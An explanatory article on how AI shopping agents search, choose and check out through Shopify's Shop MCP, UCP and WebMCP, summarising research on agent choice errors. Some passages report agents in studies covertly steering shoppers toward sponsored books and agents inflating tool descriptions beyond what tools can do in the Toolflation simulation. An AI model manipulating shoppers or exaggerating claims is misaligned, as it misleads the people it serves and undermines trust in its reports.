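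The explanation is plausible, since an agent working from an old copy of a web page may recommend boots that have sold out or gone up in price, and some shoppers will give up when they find out. But Shopify published the figure without giving either group's conversion rate, the number of searches or the period they covered. A doubling could be a rise from 0.5% to 1% or from 5% to 10%, which would mean very different things to a merchant.

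The two groups may also have differed in other ways. Assistants that use the Catalog may have had a smoother checkout, more shoppers with a saved address and card, or more shoppers who were already close to buying. Any of these could raise sales without better product data. The figure also predates the October launch, so it can't measure Shop MCP's new checkout.

A fair test would randomly assign the same kinds of requests to the Catalog or to scraped data, using the same agent and payment method. It should count returns as well as purchases, because more sales are good for the merchant but help shoppers only if they keep what they buy.

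## Checking whether the agent chose well

When an agent recommends one pair of boots out of a thousand, the shopper has to decide whether to trust the choice. A choice is good if it meets every condition the shopper set, no better offer was available, and the agent's stated reasons for it are true.

Suppose the shopper in Denver asks for new waterproof hiking boots in size 10, for no more than $150 delivered, and the search finds four offers:

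| Offer | Item price | Delivery | Total | Waterproof | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $119 | Free | $119 | No, only water-resistant | 4.5 |
| B | $145 | $12 | $157 | Yes | 4.7 |
| C | $148 | Free | $148 | Yes | 4.3 |
| D | $128 | $8 | $136 | Yes | 4.6 |

All four pass the catalog's price filter, but A would let water in, and delivery puts B over the limit. C and D both meet every condition, but D costs $12 less and has a higher rating. An agent that buys C has followed its instructions but chosen badly, and a shopper who never sees D can't tell.

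The agent's reasons matter because many shoppers will rely on them when approving an order. An agent might recommend D and add that reviewers find it true to size, when it has seen only the average rating. D is the right choice, but the shopper may skip checking the fit because of that claim.

Researchers have tested shopping agents on all of this in mock stores and simulated markets. None of these experiments used Shop MCP, so they show which mistakes to look for but not how often an agent using Shop MCP makes them.

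### Position, price and labels in a mock store

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a store that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent looked at a screenshot of the page and put one product in the cart. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so they could work out what caused the agent's choices. Their main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which now have successors.

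These models made almost no errors when the researchers told them to stay within a budget or to pick a certain color or brand, with 50 trials for each task and category. They did worse when they had to spot the better offer themselves. Among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 missed one with a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 missed it in about 15% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%. Most of these mistakes would cost a shopper little. One of the discounts tested was 1%, which is $1.50 on $150 boots, and errors became rarer as the gaps grew.

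Position had a larger effect. For each category, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page and estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice. By their estimate, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. All three models favored the top row, but their column preferences differed. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a price increase of about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

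The next table shows how an agent's chance of choosing a product changes from a baseline of 10%. The last row is calculated from the price effects Allouah and colleagues estimated.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
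| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than a 10% price cut did, even though the researchers had assigned the label at random, so it was unrelated to quality. A low-stock label had little effect or slightly lowered that chance.

The agents in these trials had a vague request, to find a good product for a typical person, so position and labels had plenty of room to influence the choice. They have less room when a shopper sets firm conditions. But when Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the position bias hardly changed. When they also told the agents to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though some position bias remained.

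The bias also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a ranked list of product data, which is closer to what an agent gets from Shopify Catalog. Shopify's ranking could therefore influence an agent even when it sees all ten results. Allouah and colleagues concluded that position effects are large, vary by model, and probably require design changes as well as better instructions to fix. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports another set of consumer-choice experiments, similarly warns that superficial cues easily sway agents' choices.

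### When agents buy from other agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides. Each customer's agent searched for a business, asked questions, received proposals and paid. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors, each with its own agent to answer customers' agents. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran every experiment five times. They tested several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some smaller open models.

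They scored a purchase by a simple rule:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wanted. If a meal costs $10 on average, its value is $20, so the right meal at $9 gives a benefit of $11. A $9 meal without the required outdoor seating results in a loss of $9, which is worse than buying nothing. The rule is harsh on near misses, but it makes sense for purchases like boots, which the customer can't wear in the wrong size.

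GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit when given the three best matches for each request. Agents that had to search for themselves did less well. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were available.

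Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better meal. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, which compared most widely, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13% of the time.

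In the same experiments, a business's position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models' choices. This seems to contradict the mock store results, where GPT-4.1 strongly favored certain positions. The difference in tasks may explain this, since an agent that can question three businesses has less need to rely on position than one choosing among eight products from a single screenshot.

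Bansal and colleagues suggested that agents should assist people with decisions rather than replace them, particularly when the stakes are high. Sellers don't race to reply first on Shop MCP, because a catalog search returns their offers together. But an agent could still settle for the first acceptable option, for example by opening one pair of boots, finding that it meets the request and looking no further.

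### Which weaknesses remain in newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest the stronger models now handle a fully stated request well. They still miss conditions the shopper leaves unsaid, and they sometimes pick the worse of two acceptable offers.

In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when the request stated every preference. All five models tested scored lower when they had to learn the preferences through conversation, partly because shoppers had not yet worked out what they wanted. Better search can't fix that problem.

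In *EComAgentBench* (2026), Du, Li and Zhang of the online marketplace Shopee looked more closely at unstated needs. They wrote 662 shopping tasks using real Amazon products and reviews. Each task had about ten conditions. Some were in the request, some in a profile the agent could open, and some came out only if the agent asked the right question. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 57.1% of the tasks right, and GPT-5.4 got 47.0%.

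Those scores understate how close the agents came, because an answer counted as right only if it was the intended product or met every condition. GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual conditions. It did best on those in the request, meeting 88%, and met about 70% of those in the shopper's profile. Almost every model opened the profile, so when an agent missed a condition there, it usually had the information and failed to use it. A shopper who has saved a shoe size in Shop therefore can't assume the agent applied it.

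Conditions that a request implied but didn't state lowered accuracy the most. Average accuracy was 51.8% for requests with at most one implied condition and 27.2% for those with three or more. Adding explicitly stated conditions had no comparable effect, so "waterproof boots with room for thick socks" is a safer request than "boots for a winter trip".

*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models available in July 2026 on tasks that included searching 785,022 listings. On the 45 tasks where the model acted as the buyer, which gave partial credit for getting some of the steps right, average scores ranged from 57.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 89.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The better models can therefore handle a very large catalog, although the long lists in the Microsoft experiments confused some older ones. Across all ten models, finding and choosing the right product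 went wrong more often than sending a valid order.

One of the paper's cases closely resembles offers C and D. The shopper wanted the best-quality product that cost at most $140 and had at least a year's warranty. Two products qualified, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and the other at $108 with a score of 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one. The order went through without an error because it was within the budget and the agent had permission to make it. Only someone who knew about both the quality instruction and the other product could tell that anything was wrong.

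Fan and colleagues also looked at why agents lost points in a broader set of 200 buying and selling tasks. Agents most commonly lost points for how they handled evidence: they missed a source, used the wrong one or made a claim that their source didn't support. Of 861 imperfect runs, 99 ended with exactly the same final record as a fully correct run, so a person who saw only the completed transaction could not have detected the error.

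Position still matters too, though perhaps less than it does for people. *Does Rank Still Matter?*, by Wadi and Ma, reports that in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, agents looked at more listings than human shoppers do. The agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, though the drop was smaller than for humans, and they were least likely to inspect those in the middle. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* like the mock-store study, names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and describes the same preferences for certain positions and for endorsed products. It gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say whether the biases have shrunk.

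Whether an agent settles too early now seems to depend on the model. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturizer, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at several more results and found a better match for $13.45. This is a single case, but it matters because some operators will run their assistants on small models to save money.

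Different models buy different things. *PriceBench* (2026) gave models the same 3,600 choices, each between two hotels. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a much smaller model, averaged $393. Phi-4 Mini gave more weight to review scores, so the extra spending wasn't all waste. But a shopper who doesn't say how much they would pay for quality leaves that decision to whichever model the assistant uses.

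AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the best agents probably make fewer errors than the tests found. The types of mistake are likely to change more slowly than the error rates, especially missed preferences, because no model can act on a preference that the shopper didn't mention and it didn't ask about.

### Winning an agent over with a better description

Sellers can ask an AI model to write product descriptions that appeal to shopping agents, then measure the result. Allouah and colleagues tried this in their mock store. They gave a model one product's details and its rivals' market shares and asked it to improve the description without inventing any features. They then ran the same 200 shopping trials with the old description and the new one.

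The new descriptions raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In three quarters of the combinations of product and model, the rewrite made no statistically significant difference. In the rest, the effect could be very large, such as 23.6 points for an iPhone case. Merchants can't count on a rewrite working, but trying one costs almost nothing, so shoppers should expect many merchants to do it.

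In *E-GEO* (2025), seven models rewrote product descriptions after a one-sentence request to improve their ranking. How much a product's ranking improved depended on which model did the rewriting and had almost nothing to do with how much text it added, so longer text doesn't seem to explain the gains.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more an agent will pay for a product when a sentence is added to its description. They showed an agent two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the value of the sentence. They ran most of the tests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures describe an older agent.

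For GPT-4o, calling a product a best seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 item. Saying that only a few were left was worth 1.6%. The most troubling result was that GPT-4o would pay about 22% more for headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for matching ones that 1 in 10 buyers return, though both descriptions state the same fact. On a $130 pair, that is about $29. The difference was 7.6% for the version of Claude Sonnet tested and zero for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

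That experiment assumed every sentence was true. The premium varied between 2.3% and 8.0% across twelve rewrites of a single description, so a merchant can gain an advantage from wording alone without lying. Whether this harms the shopper depends on what the rewrite changes. Mentioning a waterproof lining for the first time helps the agent choose well, but replacing the return rate with the share of buyers who kept the boots makes them look better without adding information.

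Rewriting that starts out honest can also drift into exaggeration. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents sold software tools to other agents. Though told only to compete, they began rewriting their descriptions to attract buyers, and with every model tested, the claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, the descriptions became so unreliable that buyers chose by position in the list instead. This was a simulation involving software tools rather than physical goods like boots, but a merchant who has an agent rewrite product descriptions still has reason to check them before they reach a catalog.

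### Whether shoppers notice

Approval is supposed to catch a poor choice before the shopper pays for it. The best available evidence on whether it does is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real Kindle catalog. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to an assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

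| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Assistant told to promote them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

Showing sponsored books first made no clear difference compared with the search page. The assistant's conversation led more people to choose sponsored books, and only 22% of those it openly tried to persuade reported any steering. The warning and label lowered the share choosing sponsored books by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. This weakens the case for relying on labels alone to protect shoppers from promoted placements.

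Afterwards, people could keep their book or swap it for $1. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups the assistant had tried to persuade, but most people who had wanted their book still wanted it.

The experiment tested deliberate promotion, whereas an agent that picks offer C over D has made an unintended mistake. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were no worse on average than the others, so keeping one wasn't necessarily an error. A shopper would probably notice boots in the wrong size more readily than a subtle sales pitch, since the size is printed on the order. A missed better offer is harder to notice because the checkout page doesn't mention it. Salvi and colleagues still show that people can feel satisfied with an assistant's help without realizing how much it shaped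 their choice, so satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent chose well.

### What to check before approving

A shopper can start by asking the agent which conditions it used and which it treated as most important. This addresses the unstated needs that agents missed in the Shopee tests and the quality instruction that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to follow. The answer should include details from the shopper's saved preferences as well as the request. If the agent lists "waterproof, under $150" but leaves out size 10, the shopper has found the problem before looking at any boots.

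The buyer can then ask the agent, "Show me the two closest alternatives, with links and the reason you rejected each." In the example, an agent that chose C should bring up D. Agents in the Microsoft market often took the first proposal, and GPT-5-mini bought the first moisturizer it opened. An agent that can't produce any alternatives may not have compared anything. The links matter because an agent can make up a reason more easily than a product page.

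The shopper should verify one condition on the merchant's own page, and it makes sense to pick the one that would make the purchase useless if it were wrong. For the boots that is "waterproof", and for a phone case it is the exact phone model. Missing or incorrect evidence was the most common cause of lost points in *Agentic Commerce World*, and Shopify warns that its AI infers some of the details in a listing. If the agent mentions what reviewers think, the shopper should ask to see the reviews. In the Shopee tests, agents did worst on conditions that depended on reviews, often because they never found the relevant text.

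A shopper can check the agent's choice by comparing its total, including delivery, with the runner-up's. Agents in the mock store sometimes overlooked small price differences, which delivery charges can reverse. A $128 pair with $25 shipping costs more than a $148 pair that ships free. To see both totals, the shopper can have the agent prepare a checkout at each store and pay for only one. This takes an extra minute and is worth it mainly when the item prices are close.

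If the agent's explanation relies on phrases like "best seller", "top pick" or "customers love it", the shopper can ask it to compare the products again on specifications, price and returns alone. GPT-4o accepted substantially higher prices for products with claims like these, and a randomly assigned "Overall Pick" label nearly doubled or more than doubled a product's chances of being chosen in the mock store. If the recommendation changes, the original one depended on the marketing.

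For an expensive purchase, the shopper can also give the same request to an assistant that runs on a different company's model. If the two assistants pick different products, the shopper has a specific pair to compare. Agreement is only weak evidence of a good choice, because the two models may share a bias.

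## Ordering from a store that runs on Shopify

Suppose the shopper in Denver has checked the agent's choice and settled on waterproof boots that a Shopify store lists at $140. To order them, the agent makes about half a dozen calls to Shopify, and the shopper decides whether to pay. Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, a guide for developers who use UCP directly, describes these calls most fully. Shop MCP goes through the same stages, though its tools may differ in some details.

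### From one pair of boots to a final total

The agent first settles the size and color. Each combination has its own identifier, and the agent orders the boots by sending that identifier rather than their name. In Shopify's sample checkout, the line for a sweater shows its title, price and picture but not its size or color. An agent that had picked the identifier for the wrong size could therefore read the whole checkout back without noticing the mistake. It's safer for the agent to look up the size again and state it when asking for approval.

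The agent then creates a cart. The shopper can still add socks or switch to another color, and the agent can read an estimated total after each change. According to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, the final amounts come from a checkout, which the agent opens by sending the cart's identifier when the shopper is ready to buy. If the agent sends the same request twice, Shopify returns the existing unfinished checkout instead of opening another.

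At first the checkout shows only the price of the boots, along with a warning that the shipping address is missing. The agent adds an email address or phone number, the delivery address and a delivery option. Shipping and tax then appear. With $8 delivery and 8% tax on the boots, both invented for this example, the amounts would be:

| | Search result | Checkout with address |
|---|---|---|
| Boots | $140.00 | $140.00 |
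| Delivery | Not shown | $8.00 |
| Tax | Not shown | $11.20 |
| Total | $140.00 | $159.20 |

The boots and delivery together cost less than the shopper's $150 limit, but tax brings the total above it. The agent can't confirm that an order meets an all-inclusive limit until this stage.

The gap can be much wider for cheap items. A developer who replied to Peter_Amadon in the Shopify developer forum thread *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?* built a checkout at a real store for a $12.99 item. Shipping added $5.99 and tax $1.56, bringing the total to $20.54, or 58% more than the item price.

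How the agent handles the checkout can also change the total. If the shopper has applied a discount code to the cart, the agent must send it again when it opens the checkout, because Shopify warns developers not to assume the code carries over. If the agent didn't resend a 10% code, the shopper would pay $14 more for the boots. Signing in may lower the price because, according to Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, a store's automatic discounts apply when the agent's request is linked to the shopper's Shop account.

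When an agent updates a checkout, it has to send the complete contents again, and Shopify removes anything the agent leaves out. For example, if an agent switched to faster delivery but didn't resend the shopper's email address, Shopify would delete the email address. The reply to each update contains the new checkout, so a careful agent compares it with the old one before continuing.

An update can also record whether the shopper agrees to marketing. In Shopify's sample request, the agent's platform gives consent for promotional emails but not for text messages. A shopper who wants neither should tell the agent.

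### Approving and paying

Once the address, delivery and total are settled, a signed-in shopper confirms the $159.20 and chooses a payment method, under the approval rule described earlier. A useful approval request would list the $8 delivery charge and the $11.20 tax separately, so the shopper can see why the total is higher than the price shown in the search.

To pay with Shop Pay, the agent's platform pays the merchant using a Shop Token, which stands in for the card details, according to Shopify's *Shop Pay handler*. One way to get the token is to place Shop Pay inside the platform's own checkout, where the shopper confirms the payment in the wallet. The agent submits the payment details and places the order by calling the "complete_checkout" tool.

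If the connection drops just after this call, the agent has no confirmation that the store received the order. Each call to "complete_checkout" therefore includes a unique key. The agent can repeat the call with the same key, and Shopify won't carry out the purchase a second time. If the agent started a new checkout instead, it could buy a second pair of boots.

### Finding out whether the order went through

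Shop MCP had no automatic notices at launch, and Shopify's November overview of the service doesn't mention any, so an agent apparently still has to call "get_checkout" repeatedly. The status in the reply determines what the agent should do next.

| Checkout status | What it means for the boots | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Something is missing, such as a postal code | Supplies it, or asks the shopper |
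| Requires escalation | The shopper has to enter or review something on the store's page | Sends the shopper the checkout link |
| Ready for complete | The address, delivery and total are settled | Places the order if it has permission, or sends the link |
| Complete in progress | The store is processing the order | Waits, then checks again |
| Completed | The order exists | Gives the shopper the order link |
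| Canceled | The checkout is invalid or has expired | Starts a new checkout |

The agent should wait until the status is "completed" before telling the shopper that the boots are ordered. Shopify tells developers to treat the order record in that reply as the confirmation. The record contains an order identifier and a link to the order's page, so the shopper can ask for the link if the agent's answer seems vague.

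When a card is declined or a product is sold out, Shopify still returns a successful reply because it processed the request, and it describes the problem in an attached message. An agent that checks only whether the call succeeded could easily report an order that doesn't exist.

Checking constantly doesn't help either, because Shopify limits how often an agent can use the checkout tools. If an agent exceeds its limit, Shopify refuses the call and says how long to wait, 30 seconds in its example. Agents that use UCP directly with a token from Shopify must also send the shopper's internet address with every call to a store, and a call from a scheduled job with no shopper present fails. These agents can't watch an unpaid checkout overnight and have to check it when the shopper comes back.

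Automatic notices exist for agents that use UCP directly, but they cover events after the purchase, such as shipping and refunds. A Shopify employee wrote in the thread Peter_Amadon started that developers can't sign up for these notices on their own.

### What sends the order back to the shopper

The agent can fix some problems without involving the shopper. For example, if the address is missing a postal code that the agent knows, the agent can add it and continue. Other problems require the shopper to make a decision or open the store's own checkout page.

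A bank may require the cardholder to prove who they are before it approves a payment, for example with a code sent by text message or a tap in the bank's app. The agent can't complete this check, called 3D Secure, for the shopper, so it sends them a link to the filled-in checkout, where they finish the purchase. The agent also sends a link when an app that the merchant has added to its checkout requires the shopper to do something.

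Some stores need information that an ordinary checkout doesn't ask for. Shopify's example is the personal customs code for shipments to South Korea. If the store declares the field in the standard format, the agent can read the requirement, ask the shopper and submit the answer. It is less clear how agents should handle fields that come from other companies' apps. In early November, someone asked on Shopify's developer forum how such apps could collect a required delivery date from an agent. A florist that makes every customer choose a date through an app may therefore have to take the order on its own page.

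An order can also be stopped by its checkout's expiry time, after which the agent has to open a new checkout. If the shopper approves $159.20 but the checkout expires before payment, the new total may be different, so the agent should ask for approval again. A cart lasts longer than a checkout, and the one in the $12.99 test had a lifetime of 30 days. But a cart's totals are estimates, so the shopper can't count on a saved cart to hold a sale price.

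The last pair in size 10 may also sell while the shopper is deciding. The checkout then returns a message that the item is unavailable. The agent can look for another store with the same boots, but that means a new checkout with its own shipping charge and return policy. It shouldn't switch to size 9.5 under the old approval.

The checkout link the agent sends may have an unfamiliar web address. Depending on the store, the address can be on the store's own domain, myshopify.com or shop.app. Anyone who has the link can open the shopper's checkout, so the shopper shouldn't share it.

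### Three routes to the same checkout

Shop MCP is one example of the first of three ways in which, according to Shopify's engineers, agents deal with websites.

In the server-side route, the agent's software sends requests to Shopify's or the merchant's server and gets data back. The shopper reads about the boots in the conversation and may never see the store's page. This is convenient, but the shopper then relies on the agent for every detail of the order, and the agent could leave out the shipping charge or describe the wrong color.

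The second route embeds the merchant's checkout in the assistant, so the shopper sees the store's own form and total and pays without leaving the app. A developer without permission to complete purchases can still offer this route. A Shopify employee recommended it in the forum thread as smoother than sending shoppers to another website.

In the third route, which Shopify calls co-browsing, the agent works alongside the shopper in a browser on the merchant's site. The browser can run on the shopper's computer or in the cloud, and the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the shopper's attention. With WebMCP, the agent can use named tools provided by the page instead of having to find and click buttons.

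| | Server-side | Embedded checkout | Working in the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the shopper sees | The agent's summary, or the store's page after a handoff | The store's checkout inside the assistant | The store's own page |
| What the agent works with | Checkout data from the server | A checkout that the shopper operates | The page and the tools it offers |
| Who places the order | The agent after approval, if it has permission; otherwise the shopper | The shopper | The agent after the shopper confirms, or the shopper |

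Shopify's engineers consider co-browsing particularly important because it lets merchants keep their visual identity and their direct relationship with customers. Yet Shopify recommends the server-side checkout to developers unless their agent already runs in the shopper's browser. These positions are compatible because co-browsing benefits merchants, while developers have less to build and maintain if their agent doesn't need an open browser.

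The embedded and browser routes make it easier for a shopper to spot a mistake, because the size and total come from the store's page. Shoppers who use Shop MCP while signed out get much the same protection, because they pay on that page. A signed-in shopper can ask for the checkout link before confirming an expensive order.

### Why most developers can't complete a checkout

Developers who use UCP directly face restrictions that depend on how well Shopify can identify their agent. Shopify sorts agents into three tiers:

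| Tier | How the agent identifies itself | Furthest it can take an order |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | It doesn't | Filling a cart |
| Signed | It signs its requests with a key that Shopify can check against the agent's public profile | Preparing a checkout for the shopper to finish |
| Token | It uses credentials that Shopify issued to the developer | Placing the order, if Shopify has also granted permission |

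Shopify says that agents with stronger identification can use more sensitive tools. Misusing search or carts does a merchant little harm, but a tool that places orders could let a thief try out stolen cards at thousands of stores. With a token, Shopify knows which developer to hold responsible and can presumably cut off that developer's access. This is probably why Shopify restricts order completion most tightly.

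Even with a token, an agent may not be allowed to place an order. The forum thread by Peter_Amadon, whose company is building a gifting service, shows that many developers have been stuck at this point. In the $12.99 test, the checkout reached "ready for complete", but when the developer tried to place the order, Shopify refused without charging anyone and gave a link for paying at the store instead. A Shopify employee later explained that "ready" describes the checkout's information, not whether the agent may complete the checkout.

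The employee confirmed that an agent can complete a purchase only if Shopify has given the developer's token the right to do so and the merchant's store has enabled that agent's sales channel. The merchant can't enable that channel until Shopify has approved the agent for direct checkout. Shopify decides case by case and has no public application or waiting list. By early November, the developers of a shopping app in India, a lock-screen assistant and a household grocery app had asked in the thread how to get access.

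Developers can avoid these conditions by using Shop MCP, provided they accept Shop accounts, or by having the agent order through a browser. In the same thread, CartAI, which sells checkout software to agent developers, wrote that its browser agents were already completing Shopify orders. Ordering through a browser doesn't require the token permission, but the agent should identify itself by signing the browser's requests. The order goes through the store's ordinary checkout page, where the shopper can see it and the merchant's usual checks apply.

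### What an agent can do in the browser

An agent can use the August tools to search a store, fill a cart, and show a particular color or size on the page, according to Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*. Everything happens in the tab the shopper is looking at. If the store normally opens a panel of suggested extras when someone adds an item, the panel also opens when the agent adds one.

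With the September checkout tools, an agent can also replace the shopper's contact and payment details, according to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*. On the "Thank you" page, the tool that reads the checkout returns the receipt instead, so the agent can confirm the order without querying a server.

The agent can't change the items once it reaches the checkout. If the shopper notices there that the boots are the wrong size, the agent has to go back to the store, correct the cart and return. It can't enter a new card either. News Wire reported that the agent can pay only with a card already saved in Shop Pay, or fill in a guest's billing address and leave the shopper to choose the payment method. The agent has no tool for canceling a checkout, but the shopper can leave the page.

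Shopify doesn't offer the tools for business-to-business orders, embedded checkouts, checkouts inside mobile apps, or carts that contain another shop's goods. On the older three-page checkout, the tools appear only if the shopper uses Shop Pay, according to News Wire. Without the tools, the agent can only hand the checkout over to the shopper or try to click through the page as a person would.

Few shoppers can use the tools yet. WebMCP is still in a trial, and agents can use it only in browsers built on Chromium, such as Chrome and Edge, not in Safari or Firefox. In mid-October, News Wire noted that Google had announced its own browser agent only for paying subscribers in the United States and India. Stores received the tools automatically, and Shopify doesn't describe a way for merchants to turn them off.

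### How much faster the browser tools are

Before WebMCP, a browser agent had to work out a page from screenshots and the page's code, then click and type. Shopify compared this kind of browser automation with its new tools, using 60 checkout attempts for each:

| | WebMCP tools | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Relative cost | 42 | 100 |
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

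The difference in success rate could be chance. There were four failures in 120 attempts, and all four happened with browser automation. If the two methods were equally reliable and the failures fell at random, the probability that all four would land on the same side is:

2 × C(60,4) / C(120,4) = 2 × 487,635 / 8,214,570 ≈ 0.12

Here C(60,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of 60. Under this calculation, called Fisher's exact test, a split this lopsided would occur about 12% of the time even if there were no real difference in reliability. Researchers usually want less than 5% before they rule out chance. A perfect score of 60 out of 60 is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

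The difference in time is much harder to attribute to chance. WebMCP was 17.1 seconds faster on average, or about 2.7 times as fast. With 60 attempts per method, chance could normally produce a gap that size only if the times had a standard deviation of more than 45 seconds. That would be an unusually wide spread for a task that took under half a minute on average even with the slower method. A large saving is also to be expected, because an agent that calls a tool doesn't have to study the page.

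The result may not carry over fully to ordinary stores. Shopify ran the test in its own test shops, according to News Wire, which cited Southern's coverage of the launch. Real stores have pop-ups, age checks and apps that add steps to the checkout. These could slow down either method, and WebMCP hands some of them back to the shopper, so fewer orders might go through without help. The test also compared two ways of working in a browser, so it doesn't show whether either is faster than Shop MCP.

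A shopper may barely notice the 17 seconds, because reading the order properly takes longer. The lower cost could matter more. Shopify's engineers hope that structured tools will let small, cheap models handle web tasks, perhaps on the shopper's own device. A small model may well be good enough to fill in an address and order boots that the shopper has already chosen, but choosing a product is harder, as GPT-5-mini's moisturizer purchase showed.

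## Ordering from a store that does not run on Shopify

If the boots are cheapest at an outdoor retailer with its own website software, the agent can't use Shopify's checkout tools, because the retailer's orders don't pass through Shopify. Since the October launch, the agent can instead pay on the retailer's site with a single-use card that Shopify supplies. The retailer isn't part of this arrangement and may refuse the agent.

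### How the purchase works

With the ordinary steps of an online order filled in, the route that Radar Digital reported would go roughly like this:

1. The agent opens the retailer's website and puts the right size in the cart.
2. It enters the shopper's name, email address and delivery address.
3. The shopper authorizes the purchase in the Shop app.
4. The agent receives the details of a single-use card.
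5. It types them into the retailer's payment form and places the order.

The report doesn't make clear whether the agent must reach the retailer's final total before it asks for authorization. That affects what the shopper agrees to, since delivery charges and tax may not appear until late in checkout.

As with a prepared checkout, an agent that misreads the conversation can't pay by itself, because it has no card until the shopper agrees in the app.

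The route may also explain an apparent contradiction in Shopify's rules, which forbid developers from building a cart or checkout for products indexed from other companies' websites. An agent with a single-use card uses the retailer's own cart rather than one of Shopify's, so it could follow the rule and still buy the boots.

The agent needs a browser to use the retailer's checkout, which is a web page. An assistant that can only chat and call tools would receive a card number but have nowhere to enter it. The agent also has to complete the purchase without structured checkout data.

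Agents that use the Shop skill may not have this option. The June version of the skill, which Johnson published for Hermes, prohibits the agent from switching to a browser checkout to get around an error in the normal payment process. A budget set for the skill probably can't be used to buy boots from an outside retailer either.

The shopper should check which email address the agent gives the retailer. Shop finds orders from non-Shopify stores through emailed receipts, so if the agent enters an address that isn't connected to the Shop account, the purchase won't show up in the app's order list.

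### What Shopify has not explained about the card

Shopify doesn't appear to have published the terms of the single-use card. Its help page for personal agents predates the launch and doesn't mention such cards. Radar Digital didn't name the bank or payment company that issues the card or list the countries where it's available. It also didn't give any limits on how much the agent can spend, which stores it can use or how long it has to use the card.

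Stripe would be a natural supplier of the card because it issues single-use cards for agents and has long processed payments for Shopify, but that isn't evidence that it issues this one. Shopify's index of products from outside websites covers only merchants that sell to the United States, which might suggest that the card began there too. Shoppers in other countries may want to check whether the app offers the card before choosing a product.

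The limit on the amount matters most when the total changes. Imagine that the shopper authorizes $150 and the retailer's last page shows $157.40, because the agent overlooked a delivery charge. The result depends on how the issuer has set up the card:

| Possible limit on the card | What happens to a $157.40 charge | Most the store could take |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the authorized amount | The issuer declines it | $150 |
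| The authorized amount plus 10% | It goes through, $7.40 above what the shopper approved | $165 |
| No limit except one use | It goes through | Whatever the shopper's account allows |

All three designs fit the description "single-use". An exact limit protects the shopper best, but it makes legitimate orders fail over small differences in the total. Allowing a margin prevents some of these failures but lets a store charge slightly more than the shopper saw. Until Shopify states its rule, the shopper can avoid the problem by asking the agent to fill in the retailer's checkout until it shows the final total, and only then request the card.

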